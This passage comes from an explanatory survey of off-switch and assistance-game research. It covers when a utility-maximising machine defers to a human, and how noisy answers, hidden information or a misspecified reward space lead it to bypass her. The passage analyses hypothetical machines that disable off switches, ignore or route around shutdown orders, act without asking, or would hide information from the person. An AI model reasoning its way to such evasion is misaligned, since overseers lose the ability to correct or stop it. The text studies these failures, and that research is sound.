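- If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. Then Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she lets the machine go ahead.

In each case the probability is the chance that she overrules what the machine would have done on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a correction, and Theorem 2 combines the two cases:

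Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction)

(In their proof they again swap the cases for positive and negative μ, but the formula they arrive at is right.)

The term |μ| Pr(correction) is the machine's expected loss if corrections came at random. The term σ²E[π′] offsets this loss to the extent that the human's decisions follow U, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how sharply her approval responds to the action's value. If she were more likely to veto actions that were better for her, E[π′] would be negative and the machine would never defer.

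Take μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, which makes the machine about 98% sure that the action is good for her. The noise level β then decides whether it defers:

| β | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\| Pr(correction) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never errs) | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.379 | −0.35 |

The σ²E[π′] column hardly changes, and the difference comes from the vetoes. At β = 2 she stops the action 38% of the time, although the machine estimates that only about 2% of such actions deserve stopping.

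With this kind of belief and this kind of person, there is a simple rule for when Δ changes sign. Take an amount u, and compare the possibility that the action is worth u with the possibility that it is worth −u. If μ is positive, the ratio of the two normal densities puts the odds at exp(2μu/σ²) to 1 that the action is the good one, and these are the odds that the machine is right if it acts on its own. The odds that the person decides correctly are exp(u/β) to 1, whichever of the two is true. If her odds are better at one value of u, they are better at all of them, and by symmetry the same holds when μ is negative. So the machine defers exactly when

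β < σ² / (2|μ|).

The machine defers when it thinks she is more likely than it is to be right. In the example, the limit on β is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125. A person with that β would wrongly reject an action worth 1 to her only about once in 3,000 times, and the machine would not defer to anyone noisier. It would defer to someone with a β of 2 only if σ were more than 2, which is four times its value in the example.

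Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that normally distributed beliefs and noisily rational people are often unnatural assumptions. They replace them with five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. The value of deferring is the expected gain from good actions she approves minus the expected loss from bad actions she fails to stop. They present the formula as valid for any belief and any pattern of human error. However, it multiplies averages, so it is exact only if her error rate within each case doesn't depend on how much is at stake. People who err mostly when little is at stake are worth deferring to more often than the formula implies.

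### The cost of too much uncertainty

If the person never errs and μ is 1, Δ rises from 0.004 when σ is 0.5 to 0.08 when σ is 1 and 0.40 when σ is 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still argue against making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine that knows nothing about the person's preferences cannot work out which action to propose.

Suppose one of ten hotels is worth 10 to the traveller and the other nine are worth −10 each. An assistant that learns from her hints proposes the right one, and she accepts it. An assistant that ignores her hints proposes one at random, and nine times out of ten she turns it down and gets nothing, so she gains 1 on average. Both assistants defer to her every time. With only two hotels, one good and one bad, she would gain 5 on average from the assistant that ignores her hints.

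Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured this loss in a model of a designer who builds a machine for customers she hasn't met. The designer knows how U varies across customers, and each customer gives the machine a noisy estimate of her own U. The designer can keep the machine uncertain by making it treat these estimates as less reliable than they are. The average value to customers was highest when the machine's σ matched the σ of a correct Bayesian update. As σ increased further, Δ kept rising but the value to customers fell, more steeply when the machine had more actions to choose from. They infer that it is probably harder to create incentives for human oversight when an AI system's decisions are more complex.

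They advise designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The designer therefore cannot set σ to whatever value would be safest. She needs to know how uncertain the machine ought to be, and for that she needs a correct model of the customers and of how they express themselves.

### Other sources of information

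In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the machine has other sources of information about U, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Suppose the hotel assistant, which believes that U lies between −40 and 60, could learn the exact value of U by reading the traveller's messages to her friends. If it locks her out, reads the messages and books only when U is positive, it earns 18 on average, the same as it would by asking. No plan can earn more, because 18 is the average of whichever is better, U or 0. If the traveller never errs, asking is therefore still as good as any other plan, but it is no longer the single best one. If she sometimes errs, reading the messages and deciding alone earns more than asking.

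A machine might also tamper with the person herself, since she is a source of information. In a preprint of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said they intended to study whether the machine would manipulate her. They expected the close link to the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead her, but did not prove this.

"The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the machine's belief about U matches the true distribution of U. The machine calculates Δ from its own beliefs, so if it gives no probability to negative values of U, Δ is zero with a rational person and negative with one who sometimes rejects good actions, however bad the hotel is. The paper leaves misspecification and repeated decisions to later work. As one way forward, it suggests looking for machine policies that work well with a whole class of human policies.

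### The premises

The results for the off-switch game rest on these premises, some of them narrower versions of the assumptions listed earlier:

1. There is one person, one machine and one decision, and the only possible outcomes are that the action happens or that it doesn't.
2. The machine's proposal does not change U, and the person doesn't mind who makes the decision.
3. She knows U and every fact on which it depends. Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when she and the machine have different information.
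4. For Theorem 1, she lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Theorem 2 lets her make mistakes, but the machine has to know how her chance of approving depends on U.
5. The machine hears her answer correctly and carries it out.
6. The machine maximises the expected value of U and has no other aim.
7. For Δ to be more than zero in Theorem 1, the machine must think that U could be positive and could be negative. For its choices to be good for her as well as by its own estimate, its beliefs about U must also be accurate.
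8. Asking costs nothing. She spends no effort on answering, and the hotel doesn't sell out while the machine waits.
9. Her decision is the only evidence about U that the machine can get before it acts.
10. For Theorem 2, the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution.

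## Deferring to a human who can err, be misheard or lack information

Under Theorem 1, a machine loses nothing by deferring to a person who always decides correctly. But if her answer can be wrong, or the machine knows something she doesn't, asking her can do more harm than good, even if the machine has accurate beliefs about U and its range of possible goals includes the true one. A machine that works only for her benefit will then sometimes act without asking her.

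### Answers that sometimes mislead

Neth points out that a person's answer may not match what she wants. A bad line may make the machine hear "yes" as "no", which a better microphone would fix. She may also be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving herself. In the model of *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a person has no incentive to lie to a machine that maximises her utility, so she would lie strategically only for a reason outside the game, such as a third person listening in.

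Neth represents all of these with one number, ε, the probability that her answer is the opposite of what she wants. Take again the hotel assistant that believes U lies between −10 and 90 and expects 40 from booking without asking. If the assistant asks, there are two ways in which it ends up booking:

- There is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, which is then worth 45 on average, and she says yes with probability 1 − ε. This contributes 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 = 40.5 − 40.5ε.
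- There is a 10% chance that she doesn't want it, in which case it costs her 5 on average, and she says yes with probability ε. This contributes −0.1 × ε × 5 = −0.5ε.

Asking is therefore worth 40.5 − 41ε. This is more than 40 only if ε is below about 1.2%, or one misleading answer in 82. At 2%, asking is worth 39.68, so the assistant books without asking.

The limit is so low because the assistant has little to gain from a correct answer and a lot to lose from a wrong one. Let G be the probability that the hotel is good for her times the average gain when it is, and L the probability that it is bad times the average loss. Booking at once is worth G − L, and asking is worth G − ε(G + L). When booking is better than not booking, the assistant asks only if ε is below L / (G + L).

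| Machine's belief about U | G | L | Machine asks only if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

Neth argues that a machine that is confident enough will not ask a person if there is any chance that the person will mislead it, even a chance below 1%.

### Hearing an answer and having to obey it

This seems to conflict with Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. When ε is 2%, the assistant meets all the theorem's conditions and still prefers not to ask.

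Out of 1,000 trips, she wants the hotel on 900 and wrongly says no on 18 of those. She doesn't want it on the other 100 and correctly says no on 98. If the assistant booked anyway on all 116 trips where she says no, she would gain 18 × 45 = 810 and lose 98 × 5 = 490. An assistant that could hear her answer and then choose would therefore book regardless of her answer, and would earn the same 40 per trip as if it had not listened. Good's theorem still holds, because the assistant loses nothing by listening.

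Deferring is different because the assistant has to carry out her decision. It gains information but can no longer book after she says no. On these 1,000 trips the lost option is worth 810 − 490 = 320, or 0.32 per trip, which is the difference between 40 and 39.68.

The same comparison works for any belief the machine holds. Acting at once and deferring lead to different outcomes only when she says no, so deferring is better exactly when the action is bad on average in the cases where she objects. The machine therefore prefers to give her a veto only if it would have dropped the action anyway on hearing her object. Neth grants that such a machine still has an incentive to listen, but calls this "cold comfort" because the machine may then ignore what it hears.

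### Which mistakes matter

Neth uses a single ε for every mistake, but Wängberg and colleagues had already given a formula with separate error rates. With only two options, any irrationality amounts to some probability of picking the worse one. They therefore model a person who errs as a perfectly rational player who sometimes has her utility function and sometimes its exact opposite. This lets them use the standard tools of game theory, which assume rational players. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that a person who tries to minimise her own utility is an artificial idea. This objection concerns the interpretation and does not change the expected values.

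Let v be the probability that she rejects a hotel she would like, and w the probability that she accepts one she wouldn't. Then asking is worth G(1 − v) − Lw. (In the printed theorem, Wängberg and colleagues multiply the loss by the chance that she decides correctly, but their proof uses the right factor.) Neth considers the case v = w = ε.

For the assistant that believes U lies between −10 and 90, asking the traveller is worth 40.5(1 − v) − 0.5w, so her rate of wrong rejections counts 81 times as much as her rate of wrong approvals. Booking without asking is worth 40. If she never rejects a hotel she would like but approves nine in ten of those she wouldn't, asking her is worth 40.05, so the assistant asks. If she instead rejects every bad hotel but also one good hotel in fifty, asking her is worth 39.69, so the assistant books without asking.

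Neth's error rate ε is also the same for a hotel worth 89 as for one worth 1, whereas a noisily rational person errs mostly when little is at stake. With the same belief, the assistant would keep asking such a person until her noise level β reached about 6.6, when about 8% of her answers would be wrong. That is more than six times the error rate it accepts when errors are equally likely at all stakes. Which pattern is more realistic depends on the source of the error. People may think harder about high-stakes decisions, but a bad phone line garbles important answers as often as trivial ones.

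### Machines with a reason not to listen

A machine that can hear the human's answer and then decide for itself may still prefer not to hear it if it does not maximise expected utility or is not certain to update by Bayes' rule.

Risk-weighted expected utility, a rule Neth takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In a simple version, a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus each step up to the next better outcome, with each step multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that far. Suppose a hotel is worth 20 to the traveller with probability 90% and −10 with probability 10%, and her answer misleads 10% of the time.

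- If the machine books at once, the gamble is worth −10 + 0.9² × 30 = 14.3.
- If she says no, the hotel is as likely to be good as bad, since each case has a 9% chance of occurring together with a no. Booking would then be worth −10 + 0.5² × 30 = −2.5, so the machine would not book.
- If the machine listens first, the result is therefore −10 with probability 1%, 0 with probability 18% and 20 with probability 81%. This is worth −10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.81² × 20 = 12.9.

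The cautious machine books without listening to the traveller because it can predict that it would obey a no and that half of all noes would be wrong. A machine that maximises expected utility would book after either answer, so it would lose nothing by listening. If the traveller's answers never misled, the cautious machine would also ask, because asking would be worth 0.9² × 20 = 16.2.

An anonymous referee suggested that designers should not build machines that give extra weight to bad outcomes or reason with ranges of probabilities. Neth finds this reasonable but answers that many people are averse to risk and unclear odds, and may want machines that share their attitude.

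The referee's suggestion does not help with errors in updating. Suppose the traveller always answers correctly, but the assistant that believes U lies between −10 and 90 thinks there is a probability ε that it will draw the opposite conclusion from her answer. Listening is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant does better not to listen if ε is above 1.2%. A machine that reasons correctly can allow for unreliable communication by giving less weight to what it hears, but it can't allow in the same way for faults in its own reasoning. Neth expects advanced machines to assign some probability to such faults, because they are physical systems that can go wrong and because even approximating Bayes' rule is intractable in general.

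These arguments assume that AI systems follow some decision rule, but Neth acknowledges that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to one. The arguments are therefore objections to the theorem's generality, not predictions about how existing systems will behave.

### Whether the machine is right to go ahead

Another referee's objection is that a machine that doubts a person's answer should not always defer to it. This is correct in the hotel example. If the machine's beliefs are accurate and ε is 2%, travellers get 40 on average from a machine that books at once and 39.68 from one that asks. Neth agrees that the machine acts rationally and that its reasoning looks acceptable from outside, if its prior is reasonable.

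With a bad prior, the same reasoning can do serious harm even if answers rarely mislead. Suppose the assistant believes that U lies between −10 and 90, but for the travellers it actually serves U lies between −60 and 40. If their answers never mislead and the assistant knows this, it asks, and they get 8 on average despite its mistaken belief. If their answers mislead 2% of the time and the assistant knows this, it books without asking, and they lose 10 on average, whereas asking would have given them about 7.5.

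Neth considers this a problem for the whole approach, which was meant to spare designers from writing down a correct reward function. Neth expects a correct prior over people's preferences to be equally hard to write down.

Designers might try to avoid the problem by building the machine to treat every answer as reliable. Neth replies that training may not allow this, and that a machine needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks. For example, a machine that assigned zero probability to deception would do badly at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other. People would be unlikely to give such a machine important work.

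Neth argues that even rare failures to defer would matter, because a single one could do lasting harm if the action is irreversible. In an example from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident that people would accept this, but has some doubt about whether their answer would reflect their preferences, it may go ahead without asking. Neth also sees no reason to think that such failures would be rare, because people often send misleading signals about what they want.

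### A rational person who sees part of the situation

The machine can also have reason to bypass a person who never makes a mistake. In the original game, she knows everything the machine knows. Garber et al. drop this assumption and let each player see only part of the situation. In their game, the person is rational, both players want the same outcome, and both know the rules and the probabilities.

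In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, either the old one (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

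| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The two of them can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. She answers as before, and the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well. With version 1.0 she would reject legacy code that works, if asked, because she can't tell it from modern code that would crash her computer. Her no is therefore a poor guide to U for the assistant, even though each of her answers is the best one given what she knows.

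A person can also learn something from being asked. If she knows that the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer that the code is modern when it asks her. Garber et al. interpret deferring in such games as a message from the machine to the person.

They also prove that if the machine has no useful information that the person lacks, there is a best pair of policies in which it always defers, even if the person doesn't know the whole situation. If instead the person has no useful information that the machine lacks, there is a best pair in which the machine never defers. Free and complete communication has a similar effect. If the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has, it can always ask, and the average rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. The average is also 2 if she tells the assistant her version and lets it decide.

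### More information, more or less deference

Between these extremes, better information never lowers the average payoff of the best pair of policies, but it can make the machine defer either more or less. Garber et al. show this with a variant of the file example that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Her version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
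| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of her version number, she says no to version 1 and yes to version 2. The assistant does best by always asking, and the average is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. If she can see the full number, she also says yes to version 1.1, which is correct for type B and wrong for type A. The assistant then asks only about type B and runs type A without asking. The average rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6, or about 1.33. Although she has more information, the assistant consults her half as often.

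In the full version of their paper, Garber et al. give an example where a better-informed machine defers more. An assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but it may introduce new ones. If she is a novice, the attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4 when there are few, some or many bugs. If she is an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. She knows how good she is, and the assistant sees the bugs. An assistant that can tell only "few" from "more than a few" asks her when there are few and otherwise goes ahead, for an average of 10/6. An assistant that can also tell "some" from "many" asks her when there are few or some, for an average of 11/6. So limiting what a machine can see, in the hope that it will rely more on people, may make it rely on them less.

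The human and the machine can tell good situations from bad ones only as finely as their information allows. New information lets them act in a better set of situations, which may require the machine to ask the human more often or less often.

Limited communication has equally mixed effects. In one game, the machine asks 20% of the time when neither player can send messages. If she can send it a single yes-or-no signal beforehand, it asks 40% of the time. In another game, the machine can make any of three observations, two of them rare. With no messages, it always asks. With two possible messages, it asks only after the rare observations, uses the messages to tell her which one it has made, and acts alone the rest of the time. With three messages, it always asks again. (With the payoffs that Garber et al. print, always asking does equally well when there are two messages, but a slightly higher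 payoff for one outcome breaks the tie.)

Garber et al. constructed these examples to show what is possible and do not establish how often such situations arise in practice. In each example, the machine bypasses the person because doing so gives her a higher average payoff, so the result is bad for her only if the payoffs omit something she cares about.

The best pair of policies also requires her to draw inferences from the machine's decision to ask. Garber et al. prove that finding such a pair is NP-complete, so it is probably intractable for large games. They therefore also study a person who decides only from what she sees and infers nothing from being asked. They cite experiments in which players who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead. The results of the operating-system and bug examples are the same for a person who makes no such inferences, because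 her answers don't change.

For this person, however, more information can lower the payoff. Suppose she can be in any of three situations and the machine sees either A or B, with all six combinations equally likely:

| Her situation | Machine sees A | Machine sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she knows which situation she is in, she says yes only in situation 1, since the average payoff in situation 2 is −0.5. The machine then does best by always asking, for an average payoff of 2/6. If she knows only whether she is in situation 3, she says yes in situations 1 and 2, because the average payoff across the two is 0.25. The machine can then ask when it sees A and switch itself off when it sees B, for an average of 3/6. If the machine could choose how much she sees, it would therefore have an incentive to hide whether she is in situation 1 or 2.

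## When the true goal is outside the machine's set of possible goals

The machines in the last section sometimes had reason to bypass a person even when the true goal was among those they considered possible. If the true goal is not among them, a machine can also learn a wrong goal from everything the person does, become almost certain of it, and treat her objections as mistakes.

### Why a missing goal never comes back

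Bayesian updating multiplies the probability each goal already has, so if the true goal starts at zero, it stays there. The other probabilities still have to add up to one, so the machine divides all its confidence among wrong goals.

Suppose the hotel assistant allows three values of θ, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and starts out thinking them equally likely. The traveller uses a wheelchair and always books the hotel with a step-free entrance, which the assistant doesn't record. On each of twenty trips she has chosen between a hotel like the Ring Road, cheap and far out, and one like the Central. The newer buildings on the outskirts are more likely to have level entrances, so she has taken the cheap hotel 18 times and the central one twice. With β at 1, the assistant calculates:

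| θ | Probability of a cheap booking | Probability of her 20 choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (price-minded) | 95.3% | 0.00094 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 (cares equally about both) | 50% | 0.00000095 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 (location-minded) | 4.7% | about 10⁻²⁴ | almost 0 |

On the next trip, only the central hotel has a step-free entrance. The assistant estimates that, if asked, she would reject the cheap hotel by mistake 4.7% of the time and lose 3 points each time, so asking would lose her 0.14 points on average. It therefore books the cheap hotel without asking, and she cannot get in. If it had asked and she had said no, its confidence that she is price-minded would have fallen only from 99.9% to 98.9%.

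Even a very small prior would have prevented this. If the assistant had initially assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to her always taking the step-free hotel, the same twenty trips would have raised it to 76%.

Statisticians have long known the general result. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameters that depends on the model, on what the prior allows and on how the data really arise. If the model is correct, this set contains only the true value. If it isn't, the set contains the best-fitting wrong values. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed for very flexible models that the posterior gathers around the permitted points with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the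 truth. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to the probability the hypothesis gives it. If she keeps taking the cheap hotel nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.02 for θ = 0.75, 0.37 for θ = 0.5 and 2.42 for θ = 0.25.

The "closest" wrong answer is therefore the one that best predicts her behaviour, which is not necessarily the one that harms her least. An assistant that believed θ was 0.5 would think the two hotels were equally good for her and would lose nothing by asking.

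The machine doesn't always settle on one wrong answer. Berk found that the set can contain several points and that the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. Suppose the assistant allows only 0.75 and 0.25, and step-free entrances are equally common in both kinds of hotel. Each cheap booking multiplies the odds on "price-minded" by e³, or about 20, and each central booking divides them by the same factor. After 100 trips, one kind of booking will typically be about ten ahead of the other, which puts the odds at e³⁰, or about ten trillion to one. Over a long enough run, the other kind will pull ahead, and the assistant will become almost certain of the opposite.

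### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines how a machine responds to a shutdown order when the true goal is missing from its set of possible goals. CIRL is the original name for assistance games. In the paper's games, a person gives orders, and the machine infers her goal, θ, from them and does whatever it expects to be best for her. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1 to her, and a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

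With probability 0.9, the machine has this reward function. With probability 0.1, the function contains a sign error, and the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine has the correct probabilities for θ but doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong. It calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and since both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever she orders.

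θ is 1 and the machine is faulty in 5% of cases, and each of these costs her 50, for an average loss of 2.5. She can never earn more than 2 in the other cases, so no way of giving orders makes the game worth playing. Even if she always gives the best order, she gets 2 in the half of cases where θ is 0 and 1 in the 45% where θ is 1 and the machine is sound, for an average of 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05.

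Carey then adds a shutdown option worth 0, which the human can order after the machine has chosen the risky action but before any harm is done. The option doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey. On the faulty machine's two hypotheses, going ahead is worth 2 or 54, so it ignores the order. It also learns nothing from the order, because on either hypothesis the human would order a shutdown only by a slip, and a slip is equally likely on both.

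If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, she can do well by ordering the safe action first, then ordering a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the state in which the shutdown button works, the faulty machine will do so. It assigns some probability to her pressing the button by mistake, and only avoiding that state guarantees that it won't be shut down.

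Carey also tried adjusting the reward for shutting down. If this reward is large, the faulty machine shuts down, but so does the sound one, so neither does any work. A subtler method, Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, makes the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the machine would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, the outcome depends on whether bypassing the button leaves the machine slightly worse or slightly better off. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic, because the machine might find another use for the button's parts.

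| Version of the game | What the faulty machine does | Can the person come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown option | Takes the risky action | No |
| Machine may ignore a shutdown order | Ignores it | No |
| Shutdown hard-coded | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Shutdown hard-coded, with a way round the button | Goes round it | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as does the sound machine | No, 0 |
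| As above, with indifference and a costly way round | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| As above, with indifference and a profitable way round | Goes round it | No |

Making the machine exactly indifferent at every step does not solve the problem either, because indifference does not determine which action it takes. If it broke every tie in the person's favour, it would defer to her wherever its choice affected the chance of a shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

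### Why the theorems do not cover this case

The off-switch theorem still holds in Carey's games, but the faulty machine does not meet the theorem's conditions. It assigns zero probability to the action being bad for her, so its incentive Δ is zero if she never errs and negative if she sometimes does. If it believes she orders a shutdown by mistake once in 200 times, and going ahead is worth 28 on average, Δ is −0.005 × 28 = −0.14. The true Δ for the same decision is very different, because when θ is 1 her shutdown order saves 50 points.

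Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relied on the machine treating a press of the button as evidence that it was mistaken. In Carey's game, the press isn't evidence of this, because the machine has no hypothesis under which it is mistaken.

Carey says that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause the same failures. To be sure of avoiding them, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and to let the machine learn the right lesson in every future situation where its goals might diverge from people's. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

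Any method can fail if its builders make mistakes, and Carey chose payoffs that made the mistake ruinous. If the human lost 20 instead of 50 from the risky action, the first game would be worth 1 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.45, and she would play it even without a button. The games therefore show what one error can do, not how often such errors occur. But a shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, so a guarantee that holds only when nothing else has gone wrong is weak.

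### Machines with too few features

The Berkeley group had examined the same weakness a few months earlier in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's model, a person orders the machine to take an action in each of many rounds, and the machine can obey or do something else. The *features* of an action are numbers that describe it, like the scores for cheapness and closeness, and its reward is their sum weighted by θ. The simulations used ten actions per round and ten features, all drawn at random, and a noisily rational person with β = 2.

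The *autonomy advantage*, A, is the extra reward a machine gets by acting on its own estimate of θ instead of obeying. A is never negative if the machine's model is right and it acts on the average θ under its posterior. The best machine obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. A rational person's order is the best action under her true θ, so the machine can rule out every θ under which it isn't. The order is then best under every remaining θ, and so under their average. If she sometimes errs, the machine eventually learns θ well enough to recognise her mistakes, and from then on obeys only her good orders. The more erratic she is, the larger A eventually becomes, but the longer the machine takes to learn θ.

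Blind obedience therefore leaves the person worse off when the model is right. Milli and colleagues then gave the machine a model with the wrong number of features. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and A was still positive and reached its maximum. With too few, it obeyed less than it should have, and A could be negative, which means the person would have been better off with a machine that did whatever she said.

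To see why, take the extreme case of a machine whose model includes only one feature. Whatever weight it gives that feature, the best action is either the one that scores highest on it or the one that scores lowest. If the human orders any of the other eight actions, the order looks like a mistake under every θ, so the machine never carries it out. A hotel assistant that considers only price and location has the same problem when a traveller tells it to book a hotel that is both more expensive and farther away than another.

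Milli and colleagues call an order *undominated* if some θ would make it the best one. They compared the optimal machine with one that ignores the prior and acts on the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the θ under which the orders so far are most probable. If the designers set the limit on the size of θ high enough, this second machine obeys the first order whenever it is undominated. It is at least as obedient to the first order as any other machine that acts on an estimate of θ. That includes the optimal machine, which may disobey if its prior strongly favors a different action.

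A wrong noise level β also doesn't affect which action the maximum-likelihood machine chooses. Under noisy rationality, the probability of an order depends only on θ divided by β. If the machine assumes twice the true β, its estimate of θ doubles, but the best action under 2θ is also the best under θ. The optimal machine lacks this protection because its prior fixes the scale of θ, so a wrong β makes it give her orders too much or too little weight relative to the prior. The proof for the maximum-likelihood machine still assumes that she is noisily rational, so it doesn't cover the wrong kind of human model.

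### A test for missing features, and a case it misses

Milli and colleagues turned the obedience of the maximum-likelihood machine into a test for missing features. The machine obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate. For each one, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had heard. Unless dominated orders are common, a machine that isn't missing features would have obeyed nearly all ten. If the number is clearly lower, the machine is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, a machine with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues did not find a similar test for the optimal machine, whose response to a first order depends on its prior.

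The test can detect missing features only if their absence makes some orders look dominated. With ten actions whose features are random, a machine that has nine or more features can always find weights that make any given action the best. It would obey a first order to take any of the ten actions, so it would pass the test even if it lacked a tenth feature that matters to her.

Carey found a different kind of gap, which arises when a programming error makes the machine treat two actions as one. Suppose that in every round the person chooses between a good action and a bad one and always orders the good one. Whenever the machine chooses the merged action for itself, it carries out the bad version. During the trial period it predicts her orders perfectly, because its model contains only one possible order. It then passes the test and carries out the bad action forever. If the good action was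 shutting down, it ignores every later order to shut down. The test misses the error because it compares the machine's account of her preferences with her orders only after the machine has interpreted both using its faulty list of actions.

### Making the reward space broader

An obvious remedy is to let the machine consider more goals. Milli and colleagues recommend this because, in their simulations, extra features did little harm and missing ones did a lot. The hotel example also suggests that adding goals need not require much more evidence. The step-free hypothesis started with a probability of one in 1,000 and reached 76% after twenty trips. If it had started at one in a million, reaching 76% would have taken about forty trips, because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against a hypothesis.

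In the example, somebody had already thought of step-free entrances and put them on the list of possible goals. But *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that even complex models may leave out something a person cares about. A machine that keeps revising its list to fit new data risks fitting only the latest observations.

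A longer list of features also makes the computation harder. If any subset of the features might matter, ten features give 1,024 subsets and thirty give more than a billion. The longer list also contains more wrong hypotheses that happen to fit the data. Among thousands of recorded facts about hotels, the assistant might find that all twenty hotels the traveller chose had a blue sign, or that all twenty had an even street number, and either would explain her bookings as well as the entrances do. More trips would eventually rule out most of these hypotheses, but until then the assistant has to spread its probability over all of them.

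A broad list of possible goals also makes it harder to notice that the right one is still missing, because the more goals the machine considers, the more likely it is that one of them will fit the person's behavior reasonably well.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Bobu and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind assistance games, gave a robot a way to detect that the true goal is missing from its hypotheses. The robot estimates θ and β together, whereas the assistant in the hotel example assumed that β was 1. If one of the robot's hypotheses is right, the person's behaviour will look fairly careful under that θ, but if none is, her behaviour will look erratic under all of them, and the most likely β will be high for every θ. (Their paper uses the inverse of this β, called the robot's "situational confidence", so there low values are the warning.) They restrict θ to vectors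 of the same length, because otherwise scaling θ and β by the same factor would describe exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose the traveller repeatedly chooses a hotel that scores 4 for both cheapness and closeness over one that scores 7 for both, because only the first has a ramp. Her choice scores 3 points lower under every θ, so the evidence always favours the largest β the assistant allows. In the earlier example, however, she took the cheap hotel 18 times out of 20. This fits a price-minded traveller with a β of about 1.4, only slightly more careless than the assistant had assumed. More trips in the same proportion would not raise an alarm, however many she took.

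Bobu and colleagues tested both kinds of case with people. Twelve volunteers guided a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

- When the volunteers tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right θ.
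- When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of its features, it spread its belief almost evenly over every θ, with the lowest confidence available.
- When they did the same from a different starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these paths the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. From all twelve demonstrations together it leaned slightly towards the laptop, but its confidence stayed low.
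- When they tried to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of its features, most people lowered it gradually, whereas the best path by the robot's formula drops straight down and stays there. A single demonstration looked noisy, but all twelve together pointed to the right θ.

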